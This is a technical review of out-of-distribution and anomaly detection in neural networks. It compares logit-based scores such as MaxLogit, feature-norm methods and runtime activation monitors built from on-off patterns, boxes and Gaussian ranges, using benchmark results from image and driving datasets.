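| Detector | StreetHazards: AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR | BDD-Anomaly: AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR |
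|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.7% | 33.7% | 6.6% | 87.7% | 24.5% | 3.7% |
| MaxLogit | 89.3% | 26.5% | 10.6% | 92.6% | 14.0% | 5.4% |
| Dropout | 69.9% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 90.8% | 16.6% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder | 66.1% | 91.7% | 2.2% | 64.0% | 74.1% | 0.7% |

The dropout detector runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how much the predictions vary. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce ordinary scenes, so it should reproduce strange objects badly.

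MaxLogit was best on every measure, and it reduced false alarms by more than one would expect from the AUROC. The AUPRs are low because anomalies cover only 0.83% of an average BDD-Anomaly image. A random detector would therefore have an AUPR of about 0.8%. MaxLogit's 5.4% is more than six times that, while the autoencoder's 0.7% is no better than chance.

*AD4AD* (2026), a benchmark of anomaly detectors for driving, argues that StreetHazards has unrealistic anomalies in parts of the scene that don't matter for driving, and that BDD-Anomaly's anomaly classes are unsuitable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the simulated objects in StreetHazards may be the wrong size or appear in unlikely places.

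### False alarms at object borders

Both scores produce many false alarms along the edges of familiar objects, but MaxLogit produces fewer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a "hand-off" between classes may be the reason. Suppose that pixels in the middle of a road have a logit of 10 for "road" and 2 for "car", and that pixels inside a car have the reverse. At the border, one logit falls as the other rises. If they cross at 9, the MSP drops from almost 1 to 0.5, while MaxLogit drops only from 10 to 9.

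The explanation depends on both logits staying high where they cross. If they crossed at 6, halfway between 10 and 2, MaxLogit would also drop sharply. Hendrycks and colleagues offered the hand-off as a possible explanation but did not measure how often it happens.

### The missing contest with activation monitors

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the Mahalanobis method, an activation monitor that measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages, adjusted for how the features normally spread. With 1,000 classes, the calculation kept returning "not a number" errors. They attributed the errors to high condition numbers, meaning the matrix describing the spread was too close to singular to invert reliably.

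This was a numerical failure, so it doesn't show how well Mahalanobis distance separates familiar from unfamiliar images. On whole photographs, the main tables compare MaxLogit only with MSP and a confidence branch, an extra output trained to estimate how reliable the prediction is. The branch averaged 76.9% on ImageNet and 31.1% on Places365, where it usually gave unfamiliar images higher confidence than familiar ones. The paper therefore supports using MaxLogit over MSP but leaves open whether activations carry a better signal than logits.

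### Standardising the maximum logit

*Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) later showed a weakness of MaxLogit on driving scenes, which is that the usual size of the largest logit depends on the predicted class. Suppose the largest logit averages 20 on familiar "road" pixels and 10 on familiar "train" pixels, both with a standard deviation of 2. A dog that the network mistakes for road, with a logit of 14, then looks more familiar than an ordinary train, even though 14 is three standard deviations below the road average.

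To correct for this, Jung and colleagues run the training images through the network and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the largest logit for each predicted class c. The new score is

s(x) = (m − μ_c) / σ_c

where m is the pixel's largest logit. The dog now scores −3 and an average train pixel 0. The method needs calibration data but still works only from logits.

Two further steps use neighbouring pixels. Border suppression replaces the scores near a class border with those of pixels further from it, working inwards from the edges of the border zone. Smoothing then averages each score with those of surrounding pixels over a wide area. The table shows the effect on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a set of real road photographs with unexpected obstacles. AP is average precision, which estimates the AUPR.

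| Score | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 92.0% | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Standardised | 96.5% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Standardised, with border suppression | 96.8% | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| Standardised, with both steps | 96.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |

The ICML version of the MaxLogit paper has the same MaxLogit result but with the FPR95 and AUPR figures swapped, giving an FPR95 of 18.8% and an AUPR of 38.1%. The swap makes MaxLogit look about twice as good as it was on both measures.

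Standardisation accounts for nearly all of the reduction in false alarms. The two neighbourhood steps raised the FPR95 of plain MaxLogit by 2.6 points, probably because they mix scores from classes with different ranges.

Jung and colleagues also measured how much the false alarms harm ordinary segmentation, using mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes. On ordinary street photographs from Cityscapes, the network's mIoU was 80.3%. When each method's threshold was set to catch 95% of the anomalous pixels in Lost and Found, mIoU fell to 19.2% with MSP, 26.2% with MaxLogit and 68.7% with the full standardised method. MaxLogit did better than MSP but still lost about two thirds of the network's original mIoU.

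The tables also include an activation monitor, a nearest-neighbour method that works on the network's internal features. On Lost and Found, it had a much better FPR95 than MaxLogit (22.3% against 38.1%) but a much lower AP (4.1% against 18.8%).

### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed results on two sets of road obstacles. One is a cleaned version of Lost and Found, which has much the same cameras, lighting and places as the Cityscapes training images. The other, the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, adds night scenes and snow. The AUPRs show how far the field has moved beyond softmax confidence:

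| Method | Signal | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | softmax output | 15.7% | 30.1% |
| Embedding Density | internal features | 0.8% | 61.7% |
| PixOOD | features of a large pre-trained network | 88.9% | 85.1% |
| RbA, trained with stand-in anomalies | class scores | 95.1% | 79.3% |

Embedding Density estimates how common a pixel's internal features are in the training data. It did twice as well as MSP on the familiar-looking streets but almost completely failed on the others. Covariate shift is a likely reason. Snow and darkness change the features of ordinary roads too, so the detector may flag the whole scene as unusual. PixOOD also relies on features, but it takes them from DINOv2, a network pre-trained on a broad range of images, and it did well on both sets.

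RbA stands for "rejected by all" and flags pixels that don't fit any known class. It did best on the first set after outlier exposure, which means training on stand-in anomalies, such as objects cut out of other photographs. Without this training, its AUPR on that set was 87.9%.

Shoeb and colleagues also tested MaxLogit on a segmentation network built on DINOv2, where its AUPR was 42.7% on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles and 60.2% on Lost and Found. Outlier exposure, scored by softmax entropy, raised these figures to 81.5% and 85.4% but lowered mIoU on the known classes by about two points. They conclude that MaxLogit clearly beats MSP, but they did not report MSP on this network. They did report softmax entropy without outlier exposure, which tied with MaxLogit on the obstacles and scored far lower on Lost and Found.

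They consider the existing benchmarks saturated. Both sets also count only objects on the road, which makes the task easier than searching a whole scene. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its method, without retraining, reached an AUPR of 92.8% on another SegmentMeIfYouCan track, which contains varied and conspicuous anomalies.

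A newer test reverses the original ranking of MSP and MaxLogit. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, recorded real streets in clear weather, rain, snow and darkness with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Networks then had to find unknown objects among the measured points. The AUROCs were:

| Segmentation network | Input | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3Former | LiDAR | 26.4% | 34.6% |
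| LCPS-lidar | LiDAR | 78.8% | 46.1% |
| Mask4Former3D | LiDAR | 79.4% | 76.4% |
| LCPS | LiDAR and camera | 77.8% | 74.6% |
| Mask4Former3D, extended | LiDAR and camera | 70.4% | 60.4% |

MaxLogit beat MSP only on P3Former, where both had an AUROC below 50%. LIDO, which computes its anomaly scores from features, had the best AUROC, 91.7%. But LIDO uses its own segmentation network, which was also the most accurate on the known classes, so its lead may come partly from the better network.

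## Why are logits larger on familiar inputs, and when does that fail?

MaxLogit works only if a network gives familiar pictures larger logits than unfamiliar ones. Training doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, so the difference has to come from the penultimate-layer features and how they align with the classifier's weights.

### Length and angle

Leaving out the constants b, the logit for class k splits into three factors:

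ℓₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θₖ

Here ‖z‖ is the length (norm) of the feature vector, ‖wₖ‖ is the length of the weight row for class k, and θₖ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose a network has only two features and two classes, with weights (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog".

| Picture | Features z | Length of z | Largest cosine | MaxLogit | MSP |
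|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | (8, 1) | 8.1 | 0.99 | 8 | 0.999 |
| Faint cat | (4, 0.5) | 4.0 | 0.99 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Strong mixture | (8, 8) | 11.3 | 0.71 | 8 | 0.50 |

The faint cat's feature vector points in the same direction as the clear cat's but is half as long, so its logit is half as large. The mixture's vector points midway between the classes but is long enough to give the same MaxLogit as the clear cat. Longer weight vectors also raise logits. If the weights for "cat" were (2, 0), the faint cat would also score 8. In trained networks the weight rows usually have nearly equal lengths, so differences in MaxLogit come mainly from the features' length and angle.

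### How training lengthens familiar features

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, but scaling the logits does. Logits of 3 and 1 give the top class a probability of 0.88, and logits of 6 and 2 give it 0.98. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) points out that once the network classifies a training picture correctly, it can reduce the loss further by making the logits larger. On a picture that the network gets wrong, larger logits increase the loss.

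In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues tracked the length of feature vectors in a small network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, with the other four as unknowns. The vectors started at similar lengths for all images, but during training they grew much more for the known classes than for the unknown ones. They argue that training keeps the feature vectors of hard, uncertain images short, and that the network treats new classes like hard images.

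*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes another mechanism. Each layer's weights respond mainly to the directions that training activations occupy. Unusual inputs have more of their activation outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. The network's constants, such as biases, then dominate, and the output moves towards the same cautious prediction for every input.

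Their experiments test covariate shift, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs, which researchers usually count as in-distribution. The shrinkage that helps MaxLogit detect unfamiliar inputs may therefore also cause false alarms on distorted versions of familiar ones.

### Missing features rather than new ones

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that MaxLogit mainly detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network learns to respond to patterns that help it recognise its classes, such as fur or wheels. A new object triggers fewer of these patterns, so its logits are lower. In a CIFAR-10 network with six known classes, about ten features had activations above 1 for familiar pictures, compared with about six for unfamiliar ones.

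Dietterich and Guyer studied which features matter by training a classifier on eight classes of everyday objects and holding out seven others as unfamiliar classes. They blurred the object in each familiar photograph, left the background sharp, and recorded which activations changed. They then split the largest logit for each unfamiliar picture into the contributions of individual features and compared these with the averages for familiar pictures.

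In the picture with the lowest MaxLogit, features that respond to a familiar object and raise the logit for its class contributed 6.2 less than usual. Features that are normally weak when the object is present, and that lower the logit when active, reduced it by another 1.1. The other two kinds of feature together reduced it by less than 0.2. Across all 857 unfamiliar pictures, nearly all the variation in MaxLogit came from the features that respond to the object and raise the logit. These features contributed more than average in the unfamiliar pictures with the highest MaxLogit, so the score fails to flag those pictures.

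The hypothesis also led to three predictions that Dietterich and Guyer tested:

- **Hidden objects should cause false alarms.** When they blurred the familiar objects, MaxLogit's AUROC fell from 67% to 54%.
- **Training on more classes should help.** They trained a network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on ten others. Adding the remaining 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%, although the score still used only the original ten logits. The extra classes also meant nine times as many classes' worth of pictures, so variety may not be the only cause.
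- **MaxLogit should beat Mahalanobis distance**, which weights features in the same way for every class. It did on all five tests, for example by 88% to 60% on CIFAR-10.

The third result has another possible explanation. Unfamiliar features tend to be short and lie near the centre of feature space, where a distance measure can misclassify them as familiar. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that halving the length of OOD features made the Mahalanobis method classify all of them as familiar. The poor Mahalanobis results may therefore reflect a fault in how the method handles length, so they don't show that activations lack the necessary information.

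### A known and an unknown object in one picture

If the hypothesis is right, MaxLogit will miss an unknown object when a familiar one is also in the picture, because the familiar object activates the expected features. Dietterich and Guyer make this prediction but do not test it.

The size of the familiar object should matter too, because many networks, including ResNet-50, average each feature over the whole picture before the last layer. If a dog that fills the frame gets a logit of 12, a dog that fills half of it might get about 6, whether the other half shows grass or an unknown machine. A direct test would be to swap the machine for grass and check whether the score barely changes.

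In Bitterwolf and colleagues' photograph of a flying fox in front of oranges, a strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which fits the prediction. But this is only one picture, and the score was softmax confidence, not the maximum logit. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. This would help only if the object finder also detects objects it was never trained to recognise.

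### Familiar attributes in unfamiliar pictures

Unfamiliar objects usually share some features with the known classes. Lei, Ji and Liu (2025) model this mathematically in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. In their model, each familiar picture contains main features of its own class, with a total strength of at least 1, and may contain minor features of other classes, with a strength of at most 0.4. For example, a car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes. Unfamiliar pictures contain only minor features and noise.

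If the network gives every feature equal weight, the largest logit measures the strongest familiar attribute, so familiar pictures always score higher. This conclusion depends heavily on assumptions that rule out an unfamiliar object with a strong familiar feature. Lei and colleagues themselves found that real networks give some outliers unexpectedly high logits.

The model also predicts false alarms. A single network may learn only one of a class's main features, such as a car's headlights, and then give a low score to a car seen from behind. If a share μ of familiar pictures shows all the main features, the false alarm rate is at most about (1 − μ)/2, or 10% when μ is 80%. Training one network to imitate an ensemble can teach it all the features, which brings this limit close to zero.

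### Is the angle or the length more useful?

Zhang and Xiang (2023) tested the two factors separately in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. MaxCosine is the largest cosine between the features and any class's weights, and MaxNorm is the length of the features. Both require access to the features, so neither is an output score.

They trained CIFAR-100 networks with three losses: ordinary cross-entropy, focal loss, which puts more weight on hard pictures, and centre loss, which also pulls features towards their class average. They combined each loss with either a standard linear classifier or a cosine classifier, which ignores the features' length during training. The table gives the average AUROC over six OOD sets:

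| Classifier | Loss | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | MaxLogit | DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Cross-entropy | 81.8% | 56.9% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Linear | Focal | 81.5% | 43.9% | 80.2% | 83.1% |
| Linear | Centre | 79.0% | 64.9% | 79.0% | 80.3% |
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 84.1% | 76.4% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| Cosine | Focal | 90.9% | 69.9% | 83.4% | 89.4% |
| Cosine | Centre | 77.4% | 89.9% | 89.6% | 89.9% |

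Zhang and Xiang conclude that MaxLogit's detection performance comes mostly from the cosine and that including the norm makes it worse. The results for linear classifiers support the first claim, but removing the norm improves those results by at most 1.3 points. With a cosine classifier and centre loss, the norm is a much better signal than the cosine.

Their method DML (decoupled MaxLogit) adds the two scores instead of multiplying them:

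DML = λ · MaxCosine + MaxNorm

They first bring the two scores to a comparable scale and tune the weight λ on Gaussian noise. On an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50, DML raised the AUROC only from 86.6% to 87.3%, but it cut FPR95 from 61.2% to 54.7%. (In this section, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs missed when 95% of familiar inputs pass.)

Changing the training made a much bigger difference. DML+ takes MaxCosine from a cosine network trained with focal loss and MaxNorm from a second cosine network trained with centre loss. On ImageNet-1K it reached an AUROC of 93.2% and an FPR95 of 29.8%, but it requires training and running two networks. MaxNorm from the centre-loss network alone reached an AUROC of 92.4%.

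In *Open-Set Recognition*, feature length alone was also a good detector on the six-class CIFAR-10 task. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out of Distribution Detection* (Park et al., 2023) reports that familiar pictures have longer features even when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks features overall. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) first selects the block of layers where feature length best separates familiar pictures from artificial outliers made from those pictures, then uses the length at that block.

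Training may explain much of the disagreement. *Simple High Quality OoD Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas et al., 2023) scaled all feature vectors to the same length during training and removed this step at test time. Length was then a good sign of familiarity, much better than after ordinary training. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the network to increase length simply to become more confident, which may obscure the relationship between length and familiarity.

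### Do more accurate classifiers detect better?

If detection depends on learning the right features, a better classifier should also be a better detector. *Open-Set Recognition* reports a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on unknown ones. That figure covers MSP and two versions of a more elaborate method, not MaxLogit, and it pools several datasets. Classification and detection are both easy on handwritten digits and hard on small ImageNet photographs, so differences between datasets could produce much of the correlation.

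A test on one dataset is more convincing. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on Tiny ImageNet and improved the recipe in stages, with longer training, more varied image distortions and softened labels. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and MaxLogit's AUROC from 69.6% to 83.0%. Across all the training recipes, most of them scored with MaxLogit, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.93.

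On ImageNet-1K, the correlation across different architectures was 0.88 for unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant classes. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both groups.

Better training also improved detection much more than the choice of score did. Across six standard tests, it raised MSP's average AUROC by about 14 points over previously published figures, while switching to MaxLogit added less than two points.

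Later results show that accuracy does not fully explain detection performance. DML+ gained more than six points of AUROC over MaxLogit on ImageNet-1K, while the network's accuracy barely changed (72.5% against 72.2%). Vaze and colleagues also found that the trend was less clear at very high accuracy, and that a vision transformer did not follow it, though its pre-training data had included some of the "unknown" classes.

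### Unfamiliar inputs with large logits

A new class that closely resembles a known one can activate nearly all the features expected of the known one. Lang and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, call this the "familiarity trap". In *Open-Set Recognition*, MaxLogit's AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 78.7% for unknown classes distant from the known ones and 72.8% for close ones. The number of unknown classes mattered far less than their similarity to the known ones. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points.

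Large logits can also occur on inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this for ReLU networks, a very common kind, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

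Now take an input x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit follows a straight line:

ℓₖ(αx) = α · sₖ + aₖ

Here sₖ and aₖ are constants for class k. The logit of the class with the largest slope sₖ exceeds the others by a growing margin, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. The proof holds for almost every direction x, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a region.

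MaxLogit can detect some of these inputs, although Hein and colleagues conclude that no method working on the classifier's output can. If the largest slope is positive, the largest logit grows without limit and the input looks more and more familiar. But if the slopes are, say, −1 and −2, the largest logit falls without limit and MaxLogit flags the input, even though softmax confidence still approaches 1. An activation monitor could in principle catch both cases, because the logits can only grow or fall without limit if the features also grow, far beyond those it has recorded.

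The theorem doesn't directly apply to real pictures, because their pixel values have a limited range. It is therefore compatible with the results of Kang and colleagues, who used ordinary pictures with moderate changes. But the failure can also occur within the normal range. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise, typically by a factor of 8.1, until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. After they clipped the pixels back to the normal range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. When they searched near noise images for the most confident prediction, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell to 3.5%.

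### Changing the training

Hein and colleagues propose a remedy called ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training). It adds noise images to the training data, searches near each one for the image that gets the highest confidence, and trains the network to give that image low confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, ACET raised the AUROC from 3.5% to 99.9% on such worst-case noise and from 85.0% to 98.1% on house numbers. The AUROC did not improve on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much like the training data (85.6% before and 85.2% after).

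LogitNorm, the method of Wei and colleagues, changes the loss instead and needs no noise images. During training, it divides the logits by their overall length ‖ℓ‖ and a constant τ before applying softmax:

loss = −log [ exp(ℓ_y / (τ‖ℓ‖)) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / (τ‖ℓ‖)) ]

where y is the true class. Making all the logits larger no longer reduces the loss, so the network has to improve their direction. At test time, the detector uses the ordinary logits again.

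With standard training on CIFAR-10, the average logit length was 12.80 on familiar pictures and 10.91 on pictures of house numbers. With LogitNorm, the lengths were 1.48 and 0.49, a ratio of about three to one. LogitNorm also reduced MSP's average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 49.5% to 15.7%, with almost no change in accuracy. Penalising large logits instead shrank them about equally for both groups, to 1.90 and 1.74, and FPR95 rose to 57.6%.

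Part of this gain is available without retraining, since the energy score already had an FPR95 of 26.8% on the standard network. LogitNorm reduced that to 19.1%. Wei and colleagues did not test MaxLogit.

The benefit also varies with the network and the data. On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm lowered MSP's FPR95 only from 81.1% to 80.2% when the unfamiliar inputs were scene photographs from Places365. When Zhang and Xiang trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, LogitNorm had a lower average AUROC than MSP with standard training (77.8% against 81.6%), although its FPR95 was slightly better. LogitNorm also makes the raw probabilities far too low to serve as confidence estimates unless an engineer rescales them with a temperature.

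## How do monitors built from on-off patterns, boxes and Gaussian ranges work?

Pictures with the same MaxLogit can have very different activations, and activation monitors can pick up the difference.

Several of these monitors come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove that programs behave correctly. Engineers in that field often run a small program, called a runtime monitor, alongside a system to warn when the system departs from its specification. Nobody can write a precise specification of what a cat looks like, so researchers use the network's behaviour on its training data instead. They record the training images' activations in a layer near the output, usually with a separate record for each class. When a new picture arrives, the monitor looks up the record for the predicted class.

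### On-off patterns

A ReLU unit is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record the state of a layer as a string of ones and zeros and store the string for every training image that the network classifies correctly. The monitor accepts a new string if its Hamming distance (the number of differing positions) from a stored string of the predicted class is at most γ.

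Suppose a layer has four units, and the training images of cats produce only the patterns 1100 and 1101. A new picture that the network labels "cat" gives 1110, which differs from 1100 in one position. The monitor accepts it if γ is 1 and raises an alarm if γ is 0. The pattern 0011 differs from the nearest stored pattern, 1101, in three positions, so it raises an alarm either way.

Such a small monitor quickly becomes useless as γ rises. It accepts 8 of the 16 possible patterns when γ is 1 and 14 when γ is 2. A layer of 40 units leaves more room to raise γ, because only 820 of about a trillion possible patterns differ from a given stored pattern in one or two positions.

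Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are merged. For the two cat patterns, the diagram checks that unit 1 is on, unit 2 is on and unit 3 is off. It skips unit 4 because the pattern is accepted whether that unit is on or off. A lookup checks each unit at most once, however many patterns the diagram holds. To allow a difference in one position, the program makes a version of the diagram for each unit that leaves out the question about that unit, then combines the versions.

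The diagram can become very large, and in practice it handles only about 200 units. For bigger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the units that most affect the predicted class's logit. They measure each unit's effect by the derivative of the logit with respect to the unit's output. In the last hidden layer, that derivative is the weight connecting the unit to the class.

They tested a 40-unit layer of a network that misclassified 1.19% of its validation images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The last column below follows from their other figures:

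| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Misclassified images that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

With a larger γ, each alarm is more likely to indicate an error, but the monitor misses most of the errors. All of these images were digits, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor detects new classes.

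Cheng and colleagues argue that the monitor offers a "sure guarantee", because an alarm always means that the pattern is absent from the stored set. This is true without any assumption about probabilities. But an alarm doesn't guarantee that the picture is out of distribution, because an ordinary cat in an unusual pose can also produce a new pattern. On a network for German traffic signs, a monitor for the stop sign flagged 33% of validation images when γ was 0.

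On-off patterns also ignore how strong the activations are. Halving every activation in a layer halves the features' contribution to MaxLogit but leaves the pattern unchanged. If unfamiliar pictures mainly produce weaker versions of familiar activations, as Dietterich and Guyer's results suggest many do, this monitor discards much of the useful signal.

### Boxes

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps the activation values and records the range of each one. For each class, the program collects the activations of correctly classified training images and groups nearby points into clusters. It adds clusters until another one would make them only slightly tighter. It then encloses each cluster in the smallest possible box, defined by a minimum and a maximum for every neuron. A new image passes if its activations lie inside any box of the predicted class.

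For example, a layer might have two neurons, and a cluster of three training pictures might have activations (1, 2), (1.5, 2.5) and (2, 3). The box for this cluster covers values from 1 to 2 for the first neuron and from 2 to 3 for the second. The monitor accepts a picture with activations (1.8, 2.2) but raises an alarm for one with (3, 2.5), because the first neuron is above its limit of 2.

With this rule, an engineer can easily see which neuron left its range and by how much, although it may not be clear what that neuron responds to. To get similar information from a low MaxLogit, the engineer would have to split it into the contributions of individual features.

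The box also accepts combinations that never occurred in training. In all three training pictures the second activation is 1 higher than the first, but in the picture that passed it is only 0.4 higher. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which also limit the sums and differences of each pair of neurons and would have rejected that picture. The number of limits grows with the square of the number of neurons, and running time on MNIST rose from 2 to 121 seconds. Boxes on four layers detected more new classes than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms, but the boxes had the advantage of more layers.

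Widening a box reduces false alarms but lets in more unfamiliar inputs. To accept (3, 2.5), the example box would have to become three times as wide around its centre, and widening both sides by that factor would make its area nine times as large. Even making every side 10% longer multiplies the volume by 45 with 40 neurons and by about 3,000 with 84. Henzinger and colleagues made this 10% change on the traffic signs, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, too few for the boxes to cover the full range of familiar inputs.

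A box monitor never rejects a picture that was used to build it. Henzinger and colleagues also prove that all its alarms are genuine once the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further picture of a known class would enlarge them. Nobody can check this condition in practice, since it covers every picture the system might ever receive. The researchers simulated convergence by adding the test images of known classes to the boxes. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because the monitor was then tested on pictures used to build it.

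Boxes need much less memory than the decision diagrams used by the on-off monitor. The on-off monitor ran out of 8 GB on a layer of 84 neurons, while a box needs only two numbers per neuron. On MNIST, a box monitor covering four layers took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images. The on-off monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the images, and it covered only one layer. The 8 seconds appear to exclude clustering, which took another 159 seconds.

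Box monitors can also support a safety proof. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe how a verifier can try to prove that no activations inside the box lead to an unsafe output. The proof only has to cover the layers after the monitored one, so it is far easier than a proof about every possible image. It holds as long as the activations stay inside the box, which the monitor checks while the system runs. A threshold on MaxLogit doesn't set such limits on the activations.

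### How tight should the boxes be?

Smaller clusters leave less empty space inside the boxes, but a cluster with a single training image gives a box that accepts almost nothing else. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) propose a way to measure how much space the boxes cover. They draw one large box around all the points of a class and divide each side into as many equal parts as there are points. Coverage is the fraction of the resulting cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their example, five points and two neurons give 25 cells, and two small boxes touch four and three of them, so the coverage is 7/25, or 28%.

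Besides the usual boxes, their monitor builds a second set from training images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. It accepts an image that falls only in the usual boxes, reports "uncertain" if the image falls in both sets, and rejects everything else. Many uncertain results suggest that the boxes are too large or that the network doesn't separate the classes well.

Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for an MNIST network, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve clustering settings, and used pictures of clothes as unfamiliar inputs. With coarse clusters, the monitors missed many of the clothes. With finer clusters, they caught more for some digits but did no better for others, so Wu and colleagues recommend tuning the monitors separately for each class.

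The best layer to monitor also varied. For MNIST, it was the output layer, where the boxes enclose the logits. For a network trained to classify clothes, it was usually the fourth layer from the end. Wu and colleagues found no general rule for choosing the layer in advance.

### Gaussian ranges

One strange training image can stretch a box a long way. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, avoid this by using averages instead of extremes. For each class and each neuron, they compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the activations, and they set the expected range to

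[μ − 2σ, μ + 2σ]

If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, about 95% of them fall in this range. The monitor counts the neurons whose activations for a picture are within their own ranges, and raises an alarm if there are too few.

In the two-neuron example, the means are 1.5 and 2.5 and both standard deviations are 0.5. The ranges are therefore 0.5 to 2.5 and 1.5 to 3.5. The picture at (3, 2.5) gets one vote out of two, and the threshold determines whether that is enough.

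The monitor can't require every neuron to stay within its range, because too many familiar pictures would fail. If 40 neurons each stayed within range for 95% of familiar pictures, independently of each other, all 40 would do so for only 13% of them. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use familiar data to set the threshold for how many neurons must be within range, so that a chosen share of that data passes. This monitor doesn't guarantee that every training image passes, but outliers affect it much less.

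The activations are only roughly Gaussian. Hashemi and colleagues plotted one random neuron from each monitored layer and found that some fit well and others less well. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan criticise the Gaussian assumption and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only that at least 75% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Their objection matters less here because the voting threshold comes from real data and doesn't depend on the Gaussian figure of 95% being right.

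A more serious limitation is that the Gaussian ranges treat each neuron separately. Like a single box, they miss pictures in which every activation is normal but the combination is not. Even so, when Hashemi and colleagues matched the false alarm rates of the two monitors, the Gaussian monitor detected new classes at least as well as the box monitor in most cases, and clearly better on CIFAR-10.

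Later layers worked better in their MNIST tests. The monitor caught 44.6% of new digits when it used the fifth of eight layers and 73.5% when it used the last. Combining the last four layers raised this to 80.0%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 6.4% to 9.8%.

### A guarantee about small changes

Cheng (2020) found in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* that slight changes in lighting on a laboratory race track could set off a monitor when nothing unusual had happened. To prevent these false alarms, Cheng proposes recording, for each training image, every activation that a slightly altered version of the image could produce.

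The program allows each input value to change by up to Δ and calculates how much each neuron's output could change. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂, both inputs are 1, and Δ is 0.1. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7, and the highest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. The program uses these ranges as inputs to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it reaches the monitored layer.

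A box monitor then encloses these ranges instead of single points. An on-off monitor marks a neuron as "don't care" if its range includes both on and off states, and the decision diagram omits the test for that neuron. Cheng proves that the monitor never raises an alarm for an input whose values are all within Δ of the corresponding values in a training image.

The theorem guarantees that the monitor raises no alarm near the training data, but not that it will detect unfamiliar inputs. The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones, because the method treats the inputs of each neuron as if they could all take their worst values at once. If Δ is too large, the monitor may accept nearly every input.

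On the track, the robust version reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng reports that it detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before, but gives no detection rates. Some other monitors with no false alarms gave very few warnings.

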